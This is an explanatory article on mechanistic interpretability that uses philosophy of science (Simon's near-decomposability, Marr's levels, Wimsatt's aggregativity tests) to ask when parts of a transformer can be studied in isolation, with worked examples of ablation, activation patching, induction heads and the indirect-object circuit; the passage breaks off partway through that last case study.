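# Studying AI Systems by Their Parts or as Wholes: Choosing the Level of Analysis

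## What are the levels of an AI system, and what does it mean to isolate a part?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Developers choose how the network learns but do not write the procedure it ends up following, so they have to look for that procedure afterwards if they want to know it. Interpretability is the field that does this. Mechanistic interpretability, one of its branches, examines the activity and weights inside a network as well as its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves that name for work in which the researcher also changes something inside the network and observes what happens.

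Anyone who studies an AI system must decide how much of it to examine. They could study a single neuron, a group of parts that work together, the whole model, or a model used with tools and other models. Smaller parts are easier to examine, but what they do may depend on the rest of the system.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every possible next token. Each input token starts out as a vector, or list of numbers, and these vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

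A layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"). The heads work side by side and move information between positions in the text, so that the last word of a sentence can draw on a name near the beginning. Each head computes which positions to draw on separately from what to copy from them. The MLP block comes after the heads and processes each position on its own. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the activities of the block's neurons. Broadly, heads route information and MLP blocks transform it or supply stored facts. Some details differ in newer models. In Llama 3, groups of heads share some weights, and DeepSeek-V3 divides MLP blocks into "experts", only a few of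 which run for any one token.

None of these components replaces the vector that it receives. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running sum is the residual stream, and for one position in the text it has the form

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP block, and $h_L$ is the stream after layer $L$. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities.

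*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It also shows that the heads within one layer are separate, because running each alone and adding up the results is mathematically identical to the usual joint calculation. Contributions from different layers are not independent, since each depends on the stream as the earlier layers left it. Changing one early head therefore alters the input to everything after it, and hence many of the later contributions.

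The stream is also crowded. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. This crowding may be one reason many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often work with features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activity that represents something recognisable, and it may span many neurons. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the pattern should change behaviour related to the concept.

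A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. The components may be attention heads and MLP blocks, or features. Some circuits are meant to explain a capability across a set of prompts, and others only the answer to a single prompt, which is a much narrower claim.

### Three meanings of "level"

Talk of "higher" and "lower" levels in a network can refer to three different things, and a pocket calculator has all of them.

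In a calculator, transistors make up logic gates, logic gates make up an adder, and the adder, keypad and display make up the calculator. These are levels of organisation, where each item is part of the next. In AI, the levels run from neuron to circuit to model to group of models.

A whole calculator can also be described in different ways. It adds numbers. It does so by writing them as digits, adding the rightmost column and carrying any excess to the left. It performs those steps in silicon, though an older machine used gears. The vision scientist David Marr set out these levels in 1982 and called them computational, algorithmic and implementational. The computational level also covers why the task is the right one for the device's surroundings. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis* that these are levels of analysis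 and have nothing to do with parts and wholes. The carrying procedure, for example, is not a component of addition in the way that a transistor is a component of an adder.

The remaining sense is depth, meaning order of processing. To add 47 and 38, the calculator has to add the 7 and the 8 before it can finish the tens column, because that column needs the carry. The circuit for the tens comes later, but it is no bigger than the circuit for the units and does not contain it. Similarly, layer 20 of a transformer runs after layer 5 but is no bigger and does not contain it. People often call late layers "higher", which means only that they run later.

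Marr's scheme applies fairly naturally to language models, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate with grammar. At the computational level, a model completes sentences grammatically. A possible algorithm is to find the subject, work out whether it is singular or plural, and pick the verb to match. The implementation would be a particular set of neurons that encode the subject's number. ("Implementation" here means the network's components, although computer chips implement those in turn.) They say most interpretability research up to 2024 had focused on implementation, with some work on algorithms and little on the computational level. An algorithmic explanation is also harder to give than it looks, because it requires working out what the network's vectors stand for. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that anyone can say that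 a trained network's representations are its vectors and its algorithm is the calculation it runs, but that is true of every network and explains nothing on its own.

Marr's levels do not correspond neatly to levels of organisation. Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski made this complaint about the brain in *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, since the brain has structure at every scale from molecules to whole systems. At each scale one can ask what the structure computes, by what procedure and in what material, so there are many levels of implementation, each with its own task description. A calculator's adder is an implementation detail to someone studying the calculator, but it has its own task, procedure and gates to someone studying the adder. The same is true of an attention head, so a proposal to study a model "at a higher level" is ambiguous until its author says whether this means a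 larger part or a more abstract description.

### Three ways to isolate a component

Churchland and colleagues wrote that the brain's structural levels are "separable conceptually but not detachable physically". What a neuron does depends on the synapses that feed it and the circuit it belongs to. The parts of an artificial network are easier to separate physically, since a researcher can record every number, copy out any component's weights, or switch a component off and restore it a moment later. But each component's behavior still depends on its surroundings. Isolating a part can mean at least three procedures, which yield different kinds of evidence.

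A researcher can read a component's activity or weights alone, much as an engineer might put a meter on the adder's output wire or trace its wiring. For a neuron, the usual method is to search a large collection of inputs for those that activate it most and look for what they have in common. For a whole layer, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the layer's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and a powerful probe may have learned the task itself. Reading weights requires no input text. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one layer and no MLP blocks, in which hardly anything stands between a head and the output. They multiplied out the matrices of individual heads to get tables showing how an earlier token changes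 the score of each possible next token.

The second procedure is removal. The engineer cuts the adder's wire and sees which sums go wrong. Similarly, an interpretability researcher ablates a component by replacing its output while the rest of the network runs. The result describes how the network behaves without that component, including any changes in what the remaining components do. Later components sometimes make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

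The engineer can also take the adder out and feed it signals by hand. This is harder in a transformer, because a head needs something to supply the residual stream it reads from. Researchers usually keep the network in place and replace the output of everything outside a proposed circuit with averages or with values from other inputs. If the behaviour persists, the circuit has passed a test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends using a wide range of prompts for this test, so that everything the circuit supposedly handles varies.

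### Ablation and activation patching, with numbers

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a model should answer "Rome". A convenient measure is the difference between two scores, the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Components that favour city names in general raise both logits, so their effect cancels out. The contributions of different components to this difference also add up, at least roughly, because the residual stream is a sum. Probabilities are much less additive. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding two points to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

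The following numbers are invented. On the Colosseum prompt, the intact model gives "Rome" a score of 14 and "Paris" a score of 9, a gap of 5. One attention head, H, contributes 2 points of that gap, and the rest of the model contributes 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that no later component uses H's output.

In a zero ablation, the researcher runs the model on the prompt, replaces H's output with zeros, lets the remaining layers run and measures the gap. A mean ablation instead uses H's average output over many prompts, which the researcher must compute first; suppose this average is worth 0.5. A resample ablation uses H's output on one other input. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in", saves H's output, which now favours Paris and is worth −1, and inserts it into a run on the Colosseum prompt.

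| Run | H | Everything else | Gap (Rome minus Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt, intact model | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Colosseum prompt, zero ablation of H | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Colosseum prompt, mean ablation of H | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Colosseum prompt, H's output from the Louvre prompt | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Louvre prompt, intact model | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Louvre prompt, H's output from the Colosseum prompt | 2 | −2 | 0 |

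Removing H therefore causes a drop of 2, 1.5 or 3 points, depending on whether we compare H with no output, its typical output, or its output when the landmark is in Paris. All three figures are correct. Zero is the most arbitrary baseline because it has no special meaning inside a network, and the later layers may never have received it in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models (networks that score the answers of other models), treats zero ablation as a fallback when no contrasting pair of inputs is available. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero and generally prefer a contrasting prompt.

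Copying a component's activity from one run into another is activation patching, and it works in both directions. Call the Colosseum prompt clean and the Louvre prompt corrupted. Resample ablation puts corrupted activity into the clean run (noising) and tests what the behaviour needs. Denoising puts clean activity into the corrupted run, as in the table's last row, and tests what is enough to bring the behaviour back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a fraction of the distance between the two intact runs:

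$$\frac{\text{patched gap} - \text{corrupted gap}}{\text{clean gap} - \text{corrupted gap}} = \frac{0-(-3)}{5-(-3)} = 0.375$$

A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The 0.375 may not reflect real recovery, because a patch that merely damaged the model, pushing all its scores closer together, would also move the gap from −3 towards 0. Checking the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" separately would help distinguish the two cases.

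Here noising removes three of the eight points and denoising restores three. The results match only because the components' effects add up. Suppose instead that a component C produces the right answer only if both A and B supply correct information. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies them all, but denoising A alone achieves nothing while B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of A and B, denoising either restores the answer, but noising either leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies the information. An investigator who patches in only one direction could therefore miss both A and B.

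A successful denoising is also easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Patching in the neuron's clean activity is sufficient to restore "Prize", but the neuron had that activity only because the head had already copied "Nobel" in the clean run.

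The result also depends on the contrast the researcher chooses. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country will reveal components that distinguish the two politicians and miss any that handle political leaders in general. Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, either by adding random noise to the subject's vectors or by substituting a similar subject. Noise produced a clear peak at the MLP blocks around layer 16, which marked them as the place where the model recalled the fact, but the peak largely disappeared with substitution. Across their settings, peaks were two to five times as high with noise. In the smaller GPT-2, noise made one head appear harmful to a task that it normally helps with, probably because the noise had disrupted the head's own input.

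That last result was an accurate measurement of a network under a condition that would never occur in ordinary use. The risk of being misled in this way is smaller in nearly decomposable networks, whose parts interact only weakly, but nobody can assume in advance that a given network is one. Reading a part, removing it and running it separately all produce facts about it under special conditions, so conclusions drawn from them may not hold in the intact model.

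## When can a part of a larger system be understood on its own?

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave an answer to this question that philosophers still argue over. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) is about systems whose many parts interact in complicated ways. The parts and the laws of their interaction may determine what such a system will do, but predicting its behavior from them can be very hard, so Simon thought a reductionist in principle might well be a holist in practice. Taking the system apart is still worthwhile if its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions within each group and weak ones between groups. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable.

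### Two rooms and four cells

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Inside, walls that insulate well but imperfectly divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The temperatures start out uneven. After a few hours, the cubicles in any one room are almost equally warm, so one thermometer per room is enough, though the rooms still differ from each other. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature.

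The building is nearly decomposable because each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. The average temperature next door matters, but not how the heat is spread among the cubicles there.

A smaller building shows how much depends on the walls. Put cells 1 and 2 in room A, and cells 3 and 4 in room B. Heat flows at rate 1 per degree of difference between two cells in the same room, and at rate $e$ between any cell in one room and any cell in the other. The temperature of cell 1 then changes according to

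$$\frac{dT_1}{dt} = (T_2 - T_1) + e\,(T_3 - T_1) + e\,(T_4 - T_1)$$

and the other three cells have matching equations. Subtracting the equation for cell 2 from the one for cell 1 makes $T_3$ and $T_4$ cancel. Averaging the two cells of each room and subtracting gives the gap between the rooms:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(T_1 - T_2) = -(2+2e)(T_1 - T_2), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(\bar{T}_A - \bar{T}_B) = -4e\,(\bar{T}_A - \bar{T}_B)$$

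So differences within a room decay at rate $2+2e$, and differences between rooms decay at rate $4e$. Suppose the cells in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees and those in room B start at 16 and 14, giving room averages of 25 and 15.

| | e = 0.01 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate within a room | 2.02 | 3 |
| Decay rate between rooms | 0.04 | 2 |
| Time for a difference within a room to halve | 0.34 | 0.23 |
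| Time for the difference between rooms to halve | 17.3 | 0.35 |
| Average of room A when its two cells are 0.2 degrees apart | 24.6 | 20.4 |

Someone who studied room A alone would predict a decay rate of 2 and a settled temperature of 25 degrees. With $e = 0.01$, both predictions are close. With $e = 0.5$, the rate is wrong by a third, and room A has lost most of its extra heat to room B by the time the two cells reach the same temperature.

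In the second case, short-run independence fails but aggregate dependence still holds. Every pair of cells across the wall exchanges heat at the same rate, so cell 1's equation contains $T_3$ and $T_4$ only as a sum, whatever the value of $e$. If the walls were uneven, aggregate dependence would also be an approximation, and would be accurate only if each room settled quickly. At $e = 1$, both decay rates are 4 and the wall between the rooms makes no difference.

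The value of $e$ at which a system stops being nearly decomposable depends on how much error the investigator can accept, and sometimes on what they want the parts to be. For example, the covalent bonds inside molecules have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for hydrogen bonds. Simon points out that if we set a cutoff just below the energy of covalent bonds and ignore every weaker bond, matter divides into molecules.

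Simon acknowledged that very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought nature was full of them and offered a parable to explain why. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about a thousand parts, and customers keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins them into larger units, ten at a time, so each interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. Simon estimated that if there is a one in a hundred chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Evolution should similarly reach complex forms sooner where stable intermediate forms exist.

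Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, extend the argument from assembly to damage and repair, since nearly independent parts can fail or change without disrupting the rest. But they add that some mechanisms, such as a regular network of simple nodes, have no nearly decomposable level between the single node and the whole network.

### When the whole is the sum of its parts

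Suppose an investigator has managed to study the parts separately. Can they then simply add up the results? The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed four tests for this. According to Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, a property of a whole is a mere aggregate if it

- stays the same when parts swap places or equivalent parts replace them;
- changes only in amount when someone adds or removes parts;
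- survives dividing the system into groups of parts and putting it back together; and
- involves no cooperation or inhibition among the parts.

Wimsatt's example is a chain of amplifiers. If three of them multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5, the chain multiplies it by 30 in any order, and an engineer can add a fourth or treat the first two as a single amplifier that multiplies by 6. With real amplifiers, however, order can matter. Suppose one doubles its input without limit, and another multiplies by 5 but cannot put out more than 20. An input of 3 comes out as 20 if the doubling amplifier is first and as 30 if it is second. Position would also matter if some of the amplifiers were wired in parallel.

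Of the examples Wimsatt tabulates, only mass passes every test without qualification. Even volume fails, because salt and water take up less room once the salt dissolves. Wimsatt thinks investigators often make a system look additive by testing it over a narrow range, and later forget how narrow the range was. The tests also depend on how the system is divided, so a property may pass for one set of parts and fail for another.

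The parts of a system that fails the tests can still be studied separately. An electronic oscillator consists of a coil, a capacitor and a resistor connected to a voltage source. None of them oscillates alone, and rearranging the connections would ruin the circuit, so its oscillation is not an aggregate property. Wimsatt calls this emergence, but does not mean anything mysterious by it. An engineer can measure each part separately and calculate the circuit's frequency from the measurements.

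Wimsatt starts from a distinction the ecologist Richard Levins drew in 1970 among three kinds of system. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as a mean. In a composed system, like the oscillator, arrangement matters, but researchers can still specify each part completely by studying it in isolation, because the parts do not change how one another respond. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together and may be hard even to identify. Wimsatt suggests dividing such a system into parts in several different ways and working out how the divisions relate.

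Studying a part on its own therefore works in aggregate and composed systems but is doubtful in evolved ones. Investigators seldom know at the start which kind of system they have.

### Decomposition and localisation

Scientists usually begin by assuming that a system can be divided into parts that can be studied separately. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) describes two strategies based on this assumption. Decomposition divides what the system does into tasks and the system itself into components. Localisation assigns particular tasks to particular components. Both can fail, because natural systems are not always as decomposable as these strategies require.

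Researchers often begin by assigning a whole ability to one part of a system. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) gives the example of Paul Broca, who in 1861 attributed articulate speech to an area in the front of the brain. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas. Further research on such a system often finds feedback from later stages to earlier ones. Bechtel and Richardson call a system with this feedback an integrated system. Its components still have different functions, but they are independent only to a first approximation, and each can adjust what the others do.

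Bechtel uses the idea of integrated systems to answer critics who argue that the brain has no separable parts because it is so densely wired. One well-known map of the macaque's visual system contains 32 areas and about 300 sets of connections, roughly a third of the possible number. Most of the connected areas send signals both ways. Recordings nevertheless indicate that different areas process colour, shape and movement. Dense wiring is therefore weak evidence that a brain has no separable parts, though the recordings only show activity in each area and don't show how each would behave without the others.

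Guessing the parts' tasks in advance is risky too. James Watt's governor kept a steam engine at a steady speed with two arms on a spindle, which swung outwards as the engine ran faster, closing the steam valve. A computer program for the same job might do a series of separate calculations. As Bechtel points out, the governor has distinct parts with distinct tasks, but they do not match the program's steps. Similarly, a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects need not contain a component for each step of the obvious procedure.

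### Looking down, up and back

Even a successful study of one component does not establish what that component is for. In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001), the philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes several ways to describe a component's activity, and an investigator who examines the component alone can give only some of these descriptions. His example is the heart, which distributes oxygen and calories to the body, pumps blood around the circulatory system, expels blood, and contracts. Only "contracts" describes something the heart does by itself, and a heart can go on contracting for a while outside the body. The other descriptions all refer to something outside the heart, such as blood or well-placed arteries.

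Craver advises scientists to look "up for roles, down for mechanisms". An investigator looks down at the heart's muscle fibres to find out how it contracts, and up at the circulatory system to find out what the contraction contributes. They can also look back at the earlier causes of an event, as a doctor does in tracing heart disease to smoking.

Studying the larger system also helps researchers decide what to look for inside a part. A heart contracts, makes noises and gives off heat, but examining the organ in isolation doesn't show which of these matters to circulation. Craver notes that the noises matter to a different mechanism, the one by which doctors diagnose patients.

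The same questions apply to an attention head. Its weights may show that it copies a certain kind of word from earlier in the text, and multiplying out its matrices may show how. Whether the copying helps the model to answer "Rome" depends on the components that read the head's output. What causes the head to copy a word on a particular prompt depends on what earlier components wrote to the residual stream. Someone studying only the head could therefore describe what it does and how, but could not establish its role or its causes on that prompt.

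Craver's levels of mechanisms are a stricter version of the levels of organisation. A component is at a lower level than a whole only if it is part of that whole and its activity contributes to what the whole does. Levels are therefore local to a mechanism, and no single set of layers runs through all of nature (Craver, *Levels*). Povich and Craver observe that it makes no sense to ask whether a hippocampus is at a higher or lower level than a horse, because no mechanism contains both. By the same standard, an attention head may be a component of the mechanism for one behaviour but not of the mechanism for another, even though it is in the same layer of the network in both cases.

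Researchers can establish that a component belongs to a mechanism by showing that changing the component changes the activity of the whole, and that changing the activity of the whole changes the component. Povich and Craver treat this test as sufficient but not necessary, because a mechanism may contain redundant parts whose removal makes no difference. So a researcher who ablates a component and sees no effect cannot conclude that the component was doing nothing.

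### Two objections

Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complexity, admired Simon's argument but thought it too hopeful. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, he agrees that complex systems have a hierarchy but argues that connections also cut across it. Simon hoped these connections were weak enough to neglect. Cilliers replies that they are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict, and suggests that complex systems are both decomposable and non-decomposable.

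The two-room example partly supports this. Suppose $e$ stays at 0.01, but a thermostat in room A switches on a large heater in room B when A's average temperature falls below 24.8 degrees. An investigator could study room B alone and get accurate results until the heater came on. Those results would then quickly become badly wrong, although the wall would insulate as well as before. Simon's mathematical result covers systems that a fixed table of exchange rates can describe, and no such table describes a thermostat. *Simon on complexity* (2013), an essay on the same paper, raises a related problem from chaos theory, that it may be impossible to separate the influences of connected subsystems when small differences can grow into large ones.

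But a nonlinear connection can be weak. If the thermostat were set to 10 degrees, it would never switch on in this building, and the rooms would be as separable as before. The objection is therefore a reason to measure interactions across the full range of conditions the investigator cares about, rather than trust an average. Simon's own building is also decomposable and non-decomposable at once, since its rooms are nearly separate over hours but not over days.

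In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2018), the computer scientist Andreas Schierwagen makes the much more sweeping claim that taking the brain apart must fail to explain it. The empirical part of the argument is that one function may be spread over many structures, one structure may serve many functions, and very different internal organisations can produce the same behaviour. The rest comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who called a system simple if a computer could simulate every model of it, and complex otherwise. Schierwagen counts the brain as complex in this sense. Such systems contain loops that decomposition breaks, so taking them apart destroys what the investigator wanted to explain.

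Rosen's argument does not apply to artificial networks, whether or not it holds for brains. A language model is a program running on a digital computer, which makes it simple by Rosen's definition, but not necessarily easy to take apart. Schierwagen equates Rosen's complex systems with the ones that Simon's method cannot decompose. The four cells with $e = 1$ are a counterexample, because a few lines of code simulate them perfectly even though they contain no rooms.

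The empirical part of the argument carries over better. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, so an investigator who expects one function per neuron will often not find it. This counts against choosing neurons as the parts, but another choice may work better. Behaviour alone may be compatible with many internal organisations, but researchers can also read and change the internals of artificial networks.

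Silberstein and Chemero offer a more moderate challenge in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*. They argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that neither decompose a system into parts nor localise its functions in them. If they are right, decomposition is one of several ways to explain a system, and which systems it suits remains an open question.

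### From rooms to a trained network

Simon's conditions compare a short run with a long run, and a transformer has nothing that quite corresponds to either. In a forward pass, which is a single run from the input tokens to the scores for the next token, every layer runs once, in order, and nothing settles towards an equilibrium. Writing a paragraph takes many passes, but those do not settle either. Investigators can still compare interactions within a group of components with interactions across groups, but they need a measure of interaction that does not involve time.

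The usual approach is to remove two components separately and then together. Let $F$ be the intact model's score on some behaviour, such as the gap between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". Let $F_{-A}$ be the score without component A, $F_{-B}$ the score without B, and $F_{-AB}$ the score without both. The pairwise interaction is the joint effect of the two removals minus the sum of their separate effects:

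$$I(A,B) = (F - F_{-AB}) - \big[(F - F_{-A}) + (F - F_{-B})\big]$$

In the invented cases below, the intact gap is 5.

| How A and B are related | Gap without A | Gap without B | Gap without both | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute independently | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Each can stand in for the other | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
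| A contribution needs both of them | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

A positive interaction means that removing both components does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Self-repair can cause this when the second component would have compensated for the loss of the first. A negative interaction means that the separate effects overlap, because removing either component already destroys the same contribution.

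Checking whether an interaction is zero applies Wimsatt's fourth test to one pair of components, with the same qualifications. The result holds for a particular behaviour, set of prompts and ablation method. It also depends on the scale. For the independent components in the table, the interaction is zero on the logit scale, but it is about 6 percentage points on the probability scale if the model chooses only between Rome and Paris. In that case, the probability of "Rome" is 99.3% in the intact model. It falls by 4.1 points without A, by 1.1 points without B and by 11.3 points without both, which is about 6 points more than the two separate falls combined.

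A group of components may not be additive even if every pairwise interaction is zero. If any one of three components is enough to keep the gap at 5, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero. But removing all three reduces the gap to 2. Testing every group of three would catch this, but a model with 1,000 components has about 166 million triples, compared with 499,500 pairs.

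To judge whether a model is nearly decomposable, a researcher would measure how strongly pairs of parts interact over many prompts and look for groups with large interactions inside and small ones between. It is best to average the absolute values of the interactions, since positive and negative ones could otherwise cancel. In Simon's example of a building divided into rooms, the groups are known in advance, but here the researcher has to find them. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, notes that tables of interactions from real systems often lack the tidy blocks of the rooms example. Yang's method groups the items connected by the strongest interactions, treats each group as a single item, and repeats the procedure with the next weaker class of interactions. Someone who knows the subject has to judge where one class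 ends and the next begins.

Yang applied the method to trade between industries. Using it on a language model would need some care, because a sorting procedure can find groups in almost any table, including one full of noise. A researcher should check that the same groups appear on new prompts.

A transformer's design does not determine what such a test would find. All components add their outputs to the residual stream, so two contributions that go straight to the final scores have an interaction close to zero, though layer normalisation keeps it from being exactly zero. But most contributions first pass through later components, which are nonlinear. Two heads in the same layer would interact strongly, even though neither takes input from the other, if a later MLP block responded only when both had written to the stream.

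The stream also lets a component in layer 2 affect one in layer 40, so position in the network is a poor guide to which components belong together. Simon made the same observation about nerve cells and telephone wires, which allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, and he preferred to identify social groups by who interacts with whom rather than by who lives near whom. The stream somewhat resembles consumption in his account of an economy. Most prices and quantities depend on only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly every industry, and Simon had to loosen the idea of near-decomposability to accommodate it. However, each component of a transformer reads the stream through weights that may pick up some directions and ignore the rest. So although any early component could influence any later one, researchers have to measure how many do so strongly.

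Training also leaves open whether a network's parts can be understood on their own. It adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single measure of error, so the components develop together, as in Levins's evolved systems, even though engineers composed the architecture. Ordinary training does not directly reward a component for being easy to separate. The parable of the watchmakers gives little reason to expect separable parts either, because an engineer can stop training halfway, save the network and resume later without losing anything.

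Networks sometimes divide up their work during training. Bechtel describes a 1991 experiment by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto, who gave a system three small networks and a gating network that decided which would respond to each input. The task was to report either which letter was present or where it was. During training, the system came to use one network for location and a different one for identity, although nobody had assigned these roles. But the researchers had supplied the separate networks and the gate, so the system learned only how to allocate the tasks. DeepSeek-V3 selects its experts in a comparable way. A standard transformer has no gate to divide the work, so every head and MLP block runs on every token.

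## Which parts of neural networks have been explained one at a time?

Researchers have to study individual cases to learn whether a transformer's parts can be understood separately, because its design and training don't settle the question. They have explained some components well enough to predict how those components respond to new inputs, and a few well enough to rebuild them by hand. Most of these explanations also had to include a few neighbouring components.

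### Curve detectors

Ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, respond to curves. *Curve Detectors*, an article from 2020, reports that each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and less and less as the curve turns away from it. Brightness, texture and colour make hardly any difference. Together the ten cover every orientation, and they are active at only about 10% of positions in an image. The network learned to detect curves even though it was trained only to classify images.

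*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) then explained how these responses arise. Earlier layers contain detectors for lines and simpler curves. A curve neuron has positive weights from the detectors that fit its preferred curve and negative weights from those that point the wrong way. The other curve neurons have rotated versions of the same weight pattern. Cammarata and colleagues read this procedure off the weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network. Rebuilding is a demanding test of the explanation because the copy will respond differently if anything important is missing.

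These neurons were unusually easy to study because only a few layers separate them from the pixels, a researcher can test them by drawing a curve at any angle, and an explanation of one neuron largely applies to the other nine. But the ten neurons were only part of how the layer represents curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a larger set of features, and found that some neurons nobody had been able to interpret also help represent interpretable features, including additional curve detectors.

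### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the head attends to the earlier "Sally" and raises the score for "Sally" as the next token.

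The copying is easy to see in the induction head's own weights, but how the head finds the right position is harder to explain. It chooses positions by comparing the vector at the current token with the vectors at earlier ones, and nothing about the token "Sally" indicates that "Aunt" came before it. An earlier head, called a previous-token head, writes to each position a copy of the token just before it, so when the induction head runs, the residual stream at "Sally" also contains information about "Aunt".

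The algebra shows what an investigator would miss by studying the induction head alone. Let $e_A$ and $e_S$ be the starting vectors of "Aunt" and "Sally". Let $P$ be the matrix that describes what the previous-token head copies, and $M$ the matrix with which the induction head scores a pair of positions. Leaving out normalisation, token positions and all other components, the score that the second "Aunt" gives to the position of "Sally" is

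$$e_A^{\top} M\,(e_S + P e_A) \;=\; e_A^{\top} M e_S \;+\; e_A^{\top} M P\, e_A$$

The first term depends on how well "Aunt" and "Sally" match each other directly, and it would be the same if "Sally" had followed some other word. The second term compares "Aunt" with the copy of "Aunt", which picks out the right position. Someone who multiplied out only the induction head's matrices would get only the first term and miss the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues found the matching pattern in a two-layer model by including $P$ in the calculation. They also found that the heads worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge about aunts or names could not help.

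A one-layer transformer cannot contain this mechanism, because it has no earlier head to do the copying. The two heads also have a negative interaction, because neither contributes much here without the other. The pair is therefore the smallest part that explains the behaviour, although it can be understood with little reference to the rest of the model.

Induction heads appear abruptly during training, along with a sharp drop in the model's errors. Sawant and Krejčí describe experiments that froze selected activity during training to find out why, and that split the mechanism into three sub-circuits. A mechanism that is useless until all its parts are in place would produce such a sudden improvement. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, gives strong causal evidence that small models without MLP blocks rely on induction heads to use earlier text, but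 only correlational evidence for larger models.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In their explanation, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. The proposed circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), grouped into seven classes.

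| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", draw on the first and record that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repeat, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the prompt, pick up the record of the repeat and steer the name movers away from "John" |
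| Name-mover heads | 3 | At the end of the prompt, draw on "Mary" and raise the score for "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | At the end of the prompt, draw on a name and lower its score |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Take over when an ablation removes the name movers |

(The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, which is "John".)

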